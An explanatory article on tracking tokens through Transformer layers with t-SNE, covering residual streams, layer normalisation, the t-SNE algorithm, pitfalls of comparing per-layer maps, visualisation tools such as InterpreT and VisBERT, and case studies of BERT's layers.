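# Following Tokens Through Transformer Layers with t-SNE

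## Hidden states and how t-SNE draws them

The Transformer is the neural network architecture behind BERT, the GPT series and nearly every large language model since. It turns a text into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, and then changes those vectors layer by layer. Each vector has hundreds or thousands of coordinates, too many to inspect by eye. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is a popular method for drawing such vectors as points on a two-dimensional map, where those with similar coordinates mostly land close together. A researcher who makes one map per layer can mark the same word in all of them and see which words surround it at each depth. The conclusions a reader can draw from these maps depend on what the points represent and which features of their arrangement t-SNE preserves.

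### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A Transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token starts out with a vector, its input embedding. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built this embedding by adding three vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position in the text, and one for its segment (first or second sentence). GPT-2 similarly adds a token vector and a position vector. Llama, Meta's model family, brings in position later, inside the attention computation, as ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* explains. This difference affects a map of the input embeddings, because two occurrences of "bank" start from the same point in Llama but from different points in BERT and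 GPT-2, where their position vectors differ.

Each layer then changes the vectors in two stages. First, self-attention computes a set of weights for each token over the tokens of the text, and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. Then a small feed-forward network runs on each token separately. Information therefore passes between tokens only through attention, in both directions in BERT but only from left to right in GPT models. In the sentence "she sat on the bank of the river", BERT's vector for "bank" can depend on "river", but GPT-2's cannot at any layer, because "river" comes later. If a GPT-2 map fails to separate the two senses of "bank" in sentences like this one, the reason is that the vector for "bank" is computed without the later words that distinguish them.

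Neither stage throws the old vector away. Each adds its output to what was there before. With $h_\ell$ for a token's vector after layer $\ell$, and $o_\ell$ for everything that layer $\ell$ adds,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + o_\ell, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h_\ell = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell .$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the token's hidden state after layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ is the input embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe the stream as a channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, and that result stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

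Because of the sum, a token's hidden states in adjacent layers have most of their terms in common. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, cite earlier work reporting that the stream often barely changes in the last layers. Tokens that are neighbours in one layer will therefore probably often be neighbours in the next, and when a token seems to leap between two late layers, the cause may be either the model or the t-SNE drawing.

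### Where layer normalisation sits

The tidy sum leaves out one component. Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which recentres and rescales a single vector. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, write it as

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own coordinates, and the model learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ in training. The operation can stand in different places, and BERT and the later GPT models differ on exactly this.

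| Placement | Vector after a stage $f$ | Models | Spread of the coordinates with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$ | original Transformer, first GPT, BERT | roughly constant |
| Pre-norm | $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ | GPT-2, GPT-3, Llama, Llama 2 | grows, exponentially once training is under way |
| Both sides of the stage | $x + \mathrm{LN}(f(\mathrm{LN}(x)))$ | Gemma 2, OLMo 2 | grows about linearly |

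BERT normalises the running sum itself, after attention and again after the feed-forward network in every layer, so the equation $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + o_\ell$ holds only up to that rescaling. GPT-2 normalises only the copy of the vector that goes into each stage, so the equation holds exactly. The term "GPT-type" is ambiguous here because *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) lists the first GPT, from 2018, with the post-norm models.

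Builders of large models moved to pre-norm because it trains more easily. When Xiong and colleagues trained a post-norm Transformer to translate German into English, they had to begin with a tiny learning rate and raise it slowly. Without that warm-up, the model scored 8.45 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality; with it, the model scored around 34. Pre-norm models could do without the warm-up. However, *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), named for the third placement in the table, followed a model of 1.5 billion parameters through its early training and found that the variance of the hidden states climbed steeply with depth in the pre-norm version, while it stayed about level in the post-norm one. Hidden states from layer 3 and layer 30 of a pre-norm model may therefore differ a good deal in magnitude. This matters a great deal for a single map of all layers, but little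 for maps fitted to each layer separately.

A model with $L$ layers yields $L+1$ vectors for each token, the input embedding and one hidden state per layer. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so it yields 13 vectors per token and 260 for a sentence of 20 tokens. BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, so it yields 25 per token. Pre-norm models apply one more normalisation after the last layer, just before the prediction, and two studies of the same model can differ in whether they take the last vector before or after that step. Studies can also record vectors at other points in a layer. The study in ICLR Blogposts recorded six per layer, including the separate outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network before the model adds them to the stream. Here, "hidden state" always means the vector at the end of the layer.

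### From distances to affinities

t-SNE begins with $n$ points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in the full space, the original high-dimensional space of the vectors. For a layer map these are the hidden states of $n$ tokens after one layer. The algorithm, as van der Maaten and Hinton set it out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008), revises an earlier method, SNE, that Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Roweis had published in 2002. It looks up only the distances between points and makes no use of what the single coordinates stand for. A rotation of the whole space would leave the result as it was.

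The first step converts distances into affinities, the weights that t-SNE gives to pairs of points as neighbours. The affinity of point $j$ as seen from point $i$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)} .$$

The numerator is a Gaussian of width $\sigma_i$ centred on $x_i$, and the denominator makes the affinities from point $i$ add up to 1. The affinities can therefore be read as the probabilities of picking each other point in a random draw of one neighbour for $i$, with the nearest points heavily favoured.

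Affinity falls steeply with distance. Suppose a token has three neighbours at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the Gaussian's width is 1. The three Gaussian terms are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$, which sum to 0.753. Dividing each by the sum gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The third neighbour is three times as far away as the first, but its affinity is about 55 times smaller.

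Who chooses the width? The user does, indirectly, by choosing a perplexity:

$$\mathrm{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i} .$$

$H_i$ is the Shannon entropy of the affinities in bits, a measure of how evenly they spread over the neighbours. In the example it is 0.786 bits, which gives a perplexity of $2^{0.786}$, or about 1.7 effective neighbours. With a width of 2 instead of 1, the affinities flatten to 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, and the perplexity rises to about 2.8. Its maximum is 3, reached when all three neighbours have equal affinities. In practice, the user fixes one perplexity for the whole data set, and the algorithm searches for the width that produces it at each point. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe the perplexity as a smooth count of effective neighbours and give 5 to 50 as typical values.

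t-SNE chooses a width $\sigma_i$ for each point, small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours. This removes much of the difference in density before the map is drawn. It also removes the overall scale, because doubling all distances doubles all widths and leaves the affinities unchanged. The growth of hidden states in GPT-2 therefore does not change a layer's own map, provided the growth stretches all distances by the same factor.

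So far the affinities are lopsided. An isolated token may have $j$ as its nearest neighbour while $j$, in a crowd, has many points closer by. t-SNE averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n} .$$

If the nearest neighbour's affinity in the other direction is only 0.10 and the data set has four points, the pair's joint affinity is $(0.81+0.10)/8$, or about 0.11. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this average to handle outliers. If joint affinities were computed directly from the distances with a single common width, a point far from all the others would have almost no affinity to any of them, and its place on the map would hardly affect the result. With the average, each point's affinities add up to more than $1/(2n)$, so every point has some effect on the layout.

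### Why the map uses a different curve

Each hidden state $x_i$ gets a point $y_i$ on the map, and t-SNE computes affinities between map points as well. Here it replaces the Gaussian with a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, also known as the Cauchy distribution:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}\left(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}} .$$

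This curve has heavy tails, so it falls off much more slowly than a Gaussian at large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced it to fix what they call the crowding problem, which arises because a plane has too little room to preserve the distances in a high-dimensional space. Eleven points can all be the same distance from one another in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A hidden state in the full space can therefore have a great many points at a moderate distance, and a map that draws its closest neighbours at the right distance has to place the rest much too far away. In the older SNE, each of these misplaced points exerts a weak inward pull. Together, these many pulls squeeze the map into its centre and close the gaps between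 natural groups.

With the heavy-tailed Student curve, moderately distant neighbours belong much farther out on the map. In the earlier example, a token has neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 in the full space. Suppose we consider only that token's affinities and place its nearest neighbour at distance 0.5 on the map. To reproduce the ratios between the affinities, the other two neighbours would be at 1.3 and 2.1 with SNE's Gaussian, but with the Student curve they must be at 2.1 and 8.2. This stretching of moderate distances removes the inward pull and opens white space between groups. It can also turn a 3 to 1 ratio of distances in the full space into 16 to 1 on the map, even when the procedure is carried out correctly.

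### The loss and what it lets through

t-SNE looks for map positions that make the $q_{ij}$ resemble the $p_{ij}$. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\,\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}} .$$

t-SNE weights each pair's mismatch by $p_{ij}$, which explains most of how its maps behave. Suppose two tokens are close neighbours with $p = 0.10$, but the map places them so far apart that $q = 0.01$. The pair adds $0.10 \times \ln 10$, about 0.23, to the loss. If the numbers are swapped, so that the map puts two dissimilar tokens side by side, the pair's own term is slightly negative, about $-0.02$. This error raises the loss only indirectly, because all the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and the excess for this pair leaves less for others. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe this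 imbalance for the original SNE, whose loss has the same form. t-SNE corrects part of it because its Student curve strongly repels dissimilar points that lie close together on the map.

t-SNE has no such correction for wrong long distances. If two tokens with almost no affinity, $p = 0.000001$, move from 20 units apart to 40, their $q$ falls to about a quarter and their term in the loss rises by roughly 0.0000014. The same fourfold drop for a pair with $p = 0.01$ raises the loss ten thousand times as much. The optimisation therefore strongly favours keeping near neighbours close together. The loss barely changes if a distant cluster ends up on the left of the map instead of the right, or twice as far away as another. When someone follows a token through the layers, the points immediately around it are better evidence than its distance from a remote group, which is weak evidence at best.

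### Finding a layout

No formula gives the best positions outright. t-SNE scatters the map points at random in a tiny cloud and improves the layout by gradient descent, which means moving every point a little, again and again, in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient for one point is

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,(y_i-y_j)\left(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1} .$$

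The gradient acts like a set of springs between points on the map. When $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart and the spring pulls them together; when $q_{ij}$ is larger, the spring pushes them apart. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent, with a momentum term that carries over part of the previous movement.

They also used early exaggeration, multiplying every $p_{ij}$ by 4 for the first 50 steps. The $q_{ij}$ still sum to 1 and cannot match the inflated targets, so the optimisation concentrates on the largest affinities and packs natural clusters into tight clumps with empty space between them. Whole clumps can then move past one another into a better overall arrangement before the exaggeration ends.

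The procedure stops at a local minimum, a layout that no small movement would improve, though a quite different layout might have a lower loss. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) call the loss "highly non-convex", meaning that it has many such minima. Two runs on identical hidden states can therefore produce different maps. Van der Maaten and Hinton conceded this but thought it tolerable, because the quality of the layouts varied little between runs in their tests. That is a fair defence for a single map, but it helps less with a series, where the reader compares positions. The loss also depends only on distances within the map, so rotating or mirroring a finished map doesn't change its loss. A token that sits at the top left after layer 5 and at the bottom right after layer 6 may not have moved relative to any other token.

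In the 2008 tests, t-SNE separated 6,000 images of handwritten digits almost perfectly into the ten digits, using the labels only to colour the points. In a variant that drew on all 60,000 images, a classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13% on the two-dimensional map, against 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values. On a set of 400 photographs of 40 people, some people's ten pictures fell into two clusters, usually because the head faced another way or because glasses or a different expression had changed the image. This happened because t-SNE grouped the photographs by distances between pixel values, which do not always correspond to identity. Clusters of hidden states call for the same caution, because a label such as "verbs" or "answer words" is the researcher's hypothesis about why the vectors lie close together.

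Van der Maaten and Hinton also acknowledged that t-SNE relies on distances between near neighbours, which become less informative when the data vary in very many independent ways. No picture in two or three dimensions can fully represent data like that. The original algorithm also compares all pairs of points, which made it impractical for more than about 10,000 points, and a thousand sentences of 20 tokens already give 20,000 hidden states per layer. Van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, largely solved this problem by approximating the gradient, so that computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and produced maps of data sets with millions of objects.

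### PCA and UMAP

Researchers often use two other projections alongside t-SNE. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on; a flat PCA map plots the first two. PCA is linear, has no settings to tune and gives the same axes every time. A researcher can also fit it to one set of hidden states and apply the same axes to another. Standard t-SNE does not allow this, because it produces positions only for the points it was given and no rule for placing new ones. PCA's weakness is that the directions of greatest variance may not be the interesting ones. Many studies use it only as a first step; van der Maaten and Hinton reduced their data to 30 dimensions with PCA before running t-SNE, both for speed and to suppress noise. UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection),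 which Leland McInnes and colleagues proposed in 2018, is nonlinear like t-SNE. It links each point to its neighbours in a graph, then computes a flat layout that preserves the graph. Its main settings are the number of neighbours and the minimum distance between points on the map. The study of GPT-2 and Llama in ICLR Blogposts used UMAP instead of t-SNE on the ground that it better maintains the relations between distant groups, with PCA alongside it as the stable frame of reference.

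## The procedure: one map per layer with the same token marked

InterpreT is an interactive program from Intel Labs that draws one t-SNE map for each layer of a Transformer and keeps a chosen token marked while the user moves from layer to layer. *InterpreT* (Lal, Ma and colleagues, 2021) presents this token tracking as a new feature, though earlier researchers had already used t-SNE to draw hidden states after each layer. Intel later built a counterpart, VL-InterpreT, for models that process both images and text.

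### From the model to the screen

A researcher first runs a trained model over a dataset offline and stores the correct answers, the model's predictions, its attention weights and the hidden states of the relevant tokens for the display. Lal and colleagues call this data the "collateral". A script then applies t-SNE to the hidden states, separately for each layer of each model, and saves the results to a file that the user opens in the program.

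Running t-SNE in advance reduces the amount of data the display has to handle. For 20,000 tokens in BERT-base, the 13 sets of hidden states contain about 200 million numbers, while the finished maps contain 520,000. But t-SNE cannot add a point to a finished map, so a user who wants to see one more sentence has to repeat the fit. Lal and colleagues say they plan to let users add and edit examples while the program runs.

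The task determines what each point represents. In one example, the model has to find the things a customer review comments on, such as "chocolate cake" in a sentence praising the cake. The map shows only these terms. The user can colour them by domain (restaurant or laptop reviews) or by how well the model did on the sentence, without changing their positions. In the other example, the model has to decide whether the pronoun "he" refers to Fred or George, and stars on the map mark the candidate words.

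When the user clicks a point, the program selects that example and keeps it highlighted across layers. It also highlights the example in a second model if both models ran on the same task and data. The user can also select a group of points and see the group's average attention weights in another panel. But if a cluster on the map is an accident of the layout, the averages describe an arbitrary group of examples.

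In outline, the procedure looks like this:

```
chosen = list of (text, position) pairs      # same list for every layer

for each text in the dataset:
    H = hidden states of the model on this text
    for each layer:
        for each chosen position in this text:
            append H[layer][position] to X[layer]

for each layer:
    Y[layer] = tSNE(X[layer], perplexity, starting positions)

save Y, labels and predictions

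when the user picks a layer:
    draw Y[layer], coloured by label
    highlight row k                          # the tracked token
```

Row *k* holds the same token in every layer, and that row number is the only link between the maps. Each t-SNE run uses the hidden states of only one layer, so Lal and colleagues speak of "disjoint t-SNE spaces".

### Choosing the tokens and the settings

Lal and colleagues do not state the perplexity, the starting positions or the number of tokens in each map, so anyone repeating the procedure has to supply these. Without the token count, readers cannot tell from the printed figures whether a token had fifty possible neighbours or five thousand. Lal and colleagues refer to their published code for the exact format of the collateral.

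The number of tokens on a map affects what it can show. In a sentence of 20 tokens, each token has 19 possible neighbours, so the perplexity cannot exceed 19. A value of 30, common for large datasets, is impossible here. At exactly 19, every affinity equals 1/19 and the map contains no information about which tokens are close to each other. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) notes that most implementations keep affinities only for a token's nearest neighbours, three times the perplexity in number, and set the rest to zero. Even a perplexity of 5, the bottom of the usual range, therefore includes 15 of the 19 other tokens. In a pool of 20,000 tokens, a perplexity of 30 includes 90 neighbours, less than half a percent of the total.

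A map of one sentence shows how all its words lie relative to one another, while a map of a dataset shows each token's closest matches from anywhere in the data. The difference matters a lot for some questions, such as whether a pronoun moves towards the noun it refers to. In a map of a large dataset, the pronoun's nearest neighbours may be hundreds of other pronouns, and the noun may appear far away even if it has come closer in the full space. A map of the single sentence does not include those other pronouns.

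An analyst can also restrict the pool to one kind of token. *Visualizing BERT*, a notebook, takes a file of sentences that all contain a given word and uses t-SNE to plot the vectors that BERT computes for that word. Since every point represents the same word, the differences between points come from context and position in the sentence rather than from spelling or word type, which suits a study of word senses. Without this restriction, the map may separate types of token when the analyst wanted to study meaning. In the notebook's map of BERT's whole vocabulary, for example, word fragments lie mostly in the lower part, away from whole words.

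Padding tokens don't belong in the pool. Models usually process texts in batches, and software adds padding to the shorter texts to make them all the same length. Padding has no content, but it would take up space on the map and places in the neighbour lists. Punctuation and the markers that BERT adds at the start of a text and between sentences are a harder case, because the model does compute with them. Dropping them from the map doesn't remove their influence on the other tokens' hidden states.

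Some words and phrases consist of several tokens. "Chocolate cake" needs at least two, so the analyst has to plot all of them, pick one or average their vectors. For attention weights, Lal and colleagues take the largest value among the phrase's tokens, but they do not state an equivalent rule for distances on the map.

If the pool is too large to fit, a random sample can take its place, but sampling can lose information about clusters. Van der Maaten and Hinton give the example of three points A, B and C at equal distances from one another. If the full data contain many points between A and B but none between A and C, then A and B probably belong to the same cluster. A sample that leaves out the points in between loses this information. To keep it, they link all the data in a graph of neighbours and start random walks from each sampled point. The affinity between two sampled points is then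 the share of walks from one that reach the other before any other sampled point, so the points left off the map still affect its layout.

Whatever the choices, they should be the same for every layer. The affinities from a token add up to 1 over the pool, so adding or removing tokens changes the affinities among the rest. A token's neighbours could then change between two maps because of the pool rather than the model.

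The same goes for choosing among repeated runs. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) describes the traditional t-SNE workflow as running the algorithm several times at various perplexities and picking the best picture. Van der Maaten and Hinton saw little harm in picking the best of several runs, because a visualisation is meant to show the structure of the data at hand and does not have to predict new data.

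If an analyst picks the clearest map separately for each layer, the series can easily make the hidden states appear to change more smoothly across layers than they do. A fixed rule, such as keeping the run with the lowest loss at every layer, prevents this.

### VisBERT: one example at a time

Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020) made nearly the opposite choices in *VisBERT*, a year before InterpreT. Their tool handles question answering, and each map shows all the tokens except padding from a single example, which consists of a question and the text that holds its answer. A slider moves through the 12 layers of BERT-base or the 24 of BERT-large, and four colours distinguish the question, the supporting facts, the predicted answer and the remaining text. Users can hide any of these groups or enter their own example.

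They can do so because VisBERT uses PCA instead of t-SNE and fits it separately for each example and layer, which is fast enough to do on request. In a 2019 study, van Aken and colleagues had compared t-SNE, PCA and independent component analysis. They judged PCA the most suitable for this purpose, partly because its clusters matched those that a standard clustering algorithm found. Lal and colleagues cite that study as a precedent for their use of t-SNE. But the two teams used their maps for different purposes, and a method that works for the few hundred tokens of one example may not be the best for a whole dataset.

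When users enter their own example in VisBERT and supply the correct answer, the tool labels the sentence containing that answer as the supporting fact. If the question requires combining facts from two sentences, the tool would therefore colour only one of them.

A third tool, *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), draws one point for each whole text in the dataset, so its maps can show which texts a model treats as similar but not what happens to a word inside them. To compare layers, it sets two maps side by side. When Li and colleagues showed the tool to 20 language researchers, some worried about how much information the projection loses, and the team agreed that the effect on users' analyses needed further study.

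| | InterpreT | VisBERT | T3-Vis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point is | a token or term | a token | a whole text |
| One map contains | chosen tokens from a dataset | the tokens of one example | a dataset or part of it |
| Projection of hidden states | t-SNE, in advance | PCA, on request | t-SNE, in advance |
| Change of layer | highlight stays on the example | slider | two maps side by side |

Even with PCA, VisBERT's layers don't share coordinates. The first axis is the direction in which the tokens vary most, and that direction may differ between layer 5 and layer 6. The sign of each axis is also arbitrary, so left and right can swap. Van Aken and colleagues say they have no reference for what a position means in a layer's original hidden-state space either, so they interpret only the distances between tokens.

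Those distances do keep their units under PCA. A PCA map is a projection of the full space, so two tokens are never farther apart on the map than in the full space, and doubling all distances in the full space doubles them on the map. Tokens that differ only in the discarded directions land on the same spot, so the map can hide a separation. But it cannot create one, a guarantee that t-SNE does not offer.

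### Movement on the map without movement in the model

Turning or mirroring a map (a matrix $R$) and shifting it (a vector $b$) moves each point from $y_i$ to $Ry_i + b$, and

$$\lVert (Ry_i+b)-(Ry_j+b)\rVert = \lVert R(y_i-y_j)\rVert = \lVert y_i-y_j\rVert .$$

The loss depends only on these distances, so it stays the same too.

Suppose the map for layer 5 has "bank" at (10, 0), "river" at (9, 1) and "loan" at (−8, 0), and the map for layer 6 has them at (−10, 0), (−9, −1) and (8, 0). From one map to the next, "bank" appears to move 20 units, across the entire picture. But the second map is the first one rotated by 180 degrees, so "bank" is still 1.4 units from "river" and 18 units from "loan".

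Van der Maaten and Hinton draw the starting positions from a tiny Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and the forces that then move the points depend only on their relative positions. In the basic version of the algorithm, every rotation or mirror image of a layout is therefore exactly as likely as the layout itself. Shifts are less of a problem in practice because the forces between any two points are equal and opposite, so the centre of the map stays where it started, near the origin.

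Using the same starting positions for every layer may make successive maps look more alike, but it adds no term to the loss that keeps a token in place. Rotating one map to match another is not always enough either, because two runs can settle into different local minima with whole clusters in different places. Pooled maps are meant to address this by fitting several layers together, and aligned maps by tying the layers' layouts to each other.

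### Movement in the model without movement on the map

The opposite failure is also possible. In GPT-2, a token's displacement between layers 5 and 6 is exactly the vector that layer 6 adds to the residual stream, and a researcher can measure its length in the full space. Separate maps don't show this length. No affinity links a token's hidden state after layer 5 to its hidden state after layer 6, so neither map's loss includes a term for how far the token moved.

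If a layer adds the same large vector to every token in the pool, all the hidden states move a long way, but the distances between them do not change. The affinities therefore stay the same, and the old map is as good as it was. The length and direction of a line connecting a token's successive positions on separate maps do not measure anything the model did, though the line may look like a trajectory.

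t-SNE also discards absolute distance, because its Gaussian widths scale with the distances. Bergam and colleagues prove that multiplying every distance in the full space by the same factor leaves t-SNE with exactly the same stationary layouts, meaning those where the gradient is zero.

Another construction from their proofs makes it possible to work out an example with numbers. Take 20 hidden states in two groups of ten, where the members of a group coincide and the groups lie a distance $D$ apart. A map can reproduce these affinities perfectly, with a loss of zero, if it places the groups at a distance of

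$$d = \sqrt{e^{D^2/2\sigma^2}-1} .$$

When the groups are $D = 1$ unit apart in the full space and the perplexity is 12.6, they are 3 units apart on the map. If they are 100 units apart in the next layer, the width $\sigma$ is also 100 times as large, and the map distance is still 3. Raising the perplexity to 17.9 brings the groups within 1 unit of each other on the map, even though nothing has changed in the full space.

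A t-SNE map has a definite size, because enlarging it changes the affinities between map points, though van der Maaten and Hinton note that this makes almost no difference for points that are already far apart. *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) observes that people often neglect the scale of such pictures. Neglecting it is mostly harmless in a single map, but becomes a problem when someone plots map distances against depth.

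InterpreT plots the average t-SNE distance between terms at each layer. For the pronoun task, one line shows the average distance between terms that the model predicts refer to the same person or thing, a second shows the average for terms it predicts are unrelated, and a third shows the difference between the two. All three cover the whole dataset, and Lal and colleagues use them to argue that BERT pulls matching terms together in its last layers.

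At any one layer, comparing matching and unrelated terms is reasonable because both averages come from the same map. The slope of a line across layers is much weaker evidence. If the average distance falls from 30 to 15 between two layers, the terms may have moved closer together, or t-SNE may have produced a more compact layout. The difference line has the same weakness, because it would also halve if the whole map shrank by half. Dividing each average by the average distance between all tokens on that map would correct for a uniform change of size, but not for the uneven way t-SNE stretches moderate distances. Computing the averages from the original hidden states avoids both problems.

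### Comparing neighbours

An analyst can compare separate maps by checking which tokens are near each other, because turning, mirroring, shifting or uniformly enlarging a map leaves every token with the same nearest neighbours. The t-SNE loss also prioritises these relations at every layer. *How smoothing the affinity matrix affects neighborhood preservation in t-SNE* (2026) states that points with strong affinities in the full space "should remain close in the embedding". The optimisation has this aim in every map but does not guarantee the result.

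If "bank" lies among words about rivers after layer 3 and among words about money after layer 9, the change of neighbours is worth investigating, wherever the two groups appear on the maps. An analyst can also check whether a token is inside a cluster with a particular label, or whether "he" is closer to "Fred" or to "George". The last comparison is safest when at least one of the names is close to "he". If both are far away, their order depends on long distances, which t-SNE represents poorly, and *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* warns that inexperienced users can mistake such artefacts for real structure.

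Neighbour overlap is the share of a token's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer's map to the next. If seven of a token's ten nearest neighbours on the map for layer 5 are still among its ten nearest on the map for layer 6, the overlap is 0.7. Some of the difference may come from t-SNE rather than the model. To check, the analyst can run t-SNE twice on the hidden states of layer 5 with different starting positions. If those two maps also share only seven of the ten neighbours, the overlap of 0.7 between layers is no evidence that layer 6 changed anything.

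## Case studies of BERT models

Between 2019 and 2021, several research teams mapped BERT's hidden states layer by layer and concluded that different layers serve different functions. The models are small and old by today's standards (BERT-base has 110 million parameters), but later tools and papers still cite the findings. These findings come from t-SNE maps, PCA maps and calculations in the full-dimensional space, and the calculations don't always agree with the maps.

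### Phrase types across the layers

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, tested whether BERT-base groups phrases by grammatical type. From a standard dataset they took 3,000 phrases with labels such as noun phrase, verb phrase and prepositional phrase, along with 500 stretches of text that are not phrases. BERT produces vectors for tokens rather than phrases, so they built a phrase vector from the hidden states of the first and last tokens, $h_i$ and $h_j$:

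$$s = [\,h_i,\; h_j,\; h_i\odot h_j,\; h_i-h_j\,].$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Each of the four blocks has 768 numbers, so a phrase vector has 3,072. The printed t-SNE maps cover layers 1, 2, 11 and 12. Phrases of the same type lie together in the maps for layers 1 and 2, while different types mix in the maps for layers 11 and 12. Jawahar and colleagues concluded from this that the lower layers capture information about phrases and the upper layers dilute it.

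They checked this by running k-means on the phrase vectors. K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, *k*, so that each point lies near the centre of its cluster. They set *k* to 10, which they give as the number of phrase types, and compared the clusters with the labels using normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the clusters carry no information about the labels and 1 if they match the labels perfectly. NMI fell from 0.38 at layer 1 to 0.16 at layer 8 and was 0.19 at the last layer. The fading is not an artefact of the t-SNE maps, because this check did not use t-SNE and *k* was not chosen by looking at a map.

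Does BERT lose the grammar, then? Jawahar and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property of a sentence from BERT's vector for the marker at the start of the text. Their scores follow a different course from the clusters:

| Layer | Phrase clusters (NMI) | Probe: sentence length | Probe: main phrases of the sentence | Probe: swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
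| 1 | 0.38 | 93.9 | 63.6 | 53.9 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 59.3 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 88.4 | 83.3 | 71.1 |
| 9 | 0.17 | 80.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 69.5 | 76.5 | 74.9 |

Between layers 1 and 6, the clusters lost almost half their agreement with the phrase labels, while the probe for the sequence of main phrases in the sentence gained about 20 points. The two measurements use different vectors and labels, so they do not contradict each other. A category that fades from a map may still be present in the model, because K-means and t-SNE mainly reflect the largest contributions to distance, while a probe can isolate a small difference.

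The early clusters may also reflect phrase type less than they appear to. In a one-word phrase, the first and last tokens are usually the same, so the block $h_i-h_j$ contains only zeros. A prepositional phrase in this dataset is normally just the preposition, such as "of" or "in", so these phrases would resemble one another even before BERT had processed their grammar. Applying k-means to the input embeddings, or to a BERT with random weights, would show how much of the 0.38 comes from this. Jawahar and colleagues did run the probes on a random BERT, which predicted sentence length better than the trained model in the upper layers, by 21 points at layer 12. They report no such comparison for the clusters.

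A larger grammatical unit, the construction, shows nearly the opposite result. A construction is a sentence pattern with a meaning of its own, as "she baked him a cake" conveys a transfer. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), sentences from fiction covering four constructions were mixed together in layers 1 and 2, formed the most distinct clusters in layers 3 to 6, and changed little after that. A plausible reason is that no single word identifies a construction, so BERT has to combine information from several words before the constructions can separate.

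*Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure* (2021) tested the role of phrases by altering sentences. Shuffling a sentence in small blocks of words changed BERT's vectors from the early layers on. Shuffling larger blocks, which kept most words next to their original neighbours, changed the vectors only in deeper layers. Swapping two groups of words changed the vectors less if the swap left phrases intact. Phrase boundaries therefore affect what BERT computes, whether or not phrases of the same type appear together on a t-SNE map.

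### Four phases of answering a question

Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known account of BERT's layers as a sequence of steps in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* They fine-tuned BERT (trained it further for a specific task) on three sets of questions. SQuAD has 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages that contain the answer. HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that require facts from several parts of a text. bAbI has 20 artificial reasoning tasks with a vocabulary of about 230 words. BERT scored 87.9 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI, but 56.8 on HotpotQA when the text included distracting facts, below the 66.0 of an older baseline.

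Van Aken and colleagues tried three projections and present their findings with PCA because it gave "the most distinct clusters". The four phases therefore come from PCA maps. The study offers no evidence that conclusions from t-SNE maps are sound, although Lal and colleagues cite it as a precedent for InterpreT.

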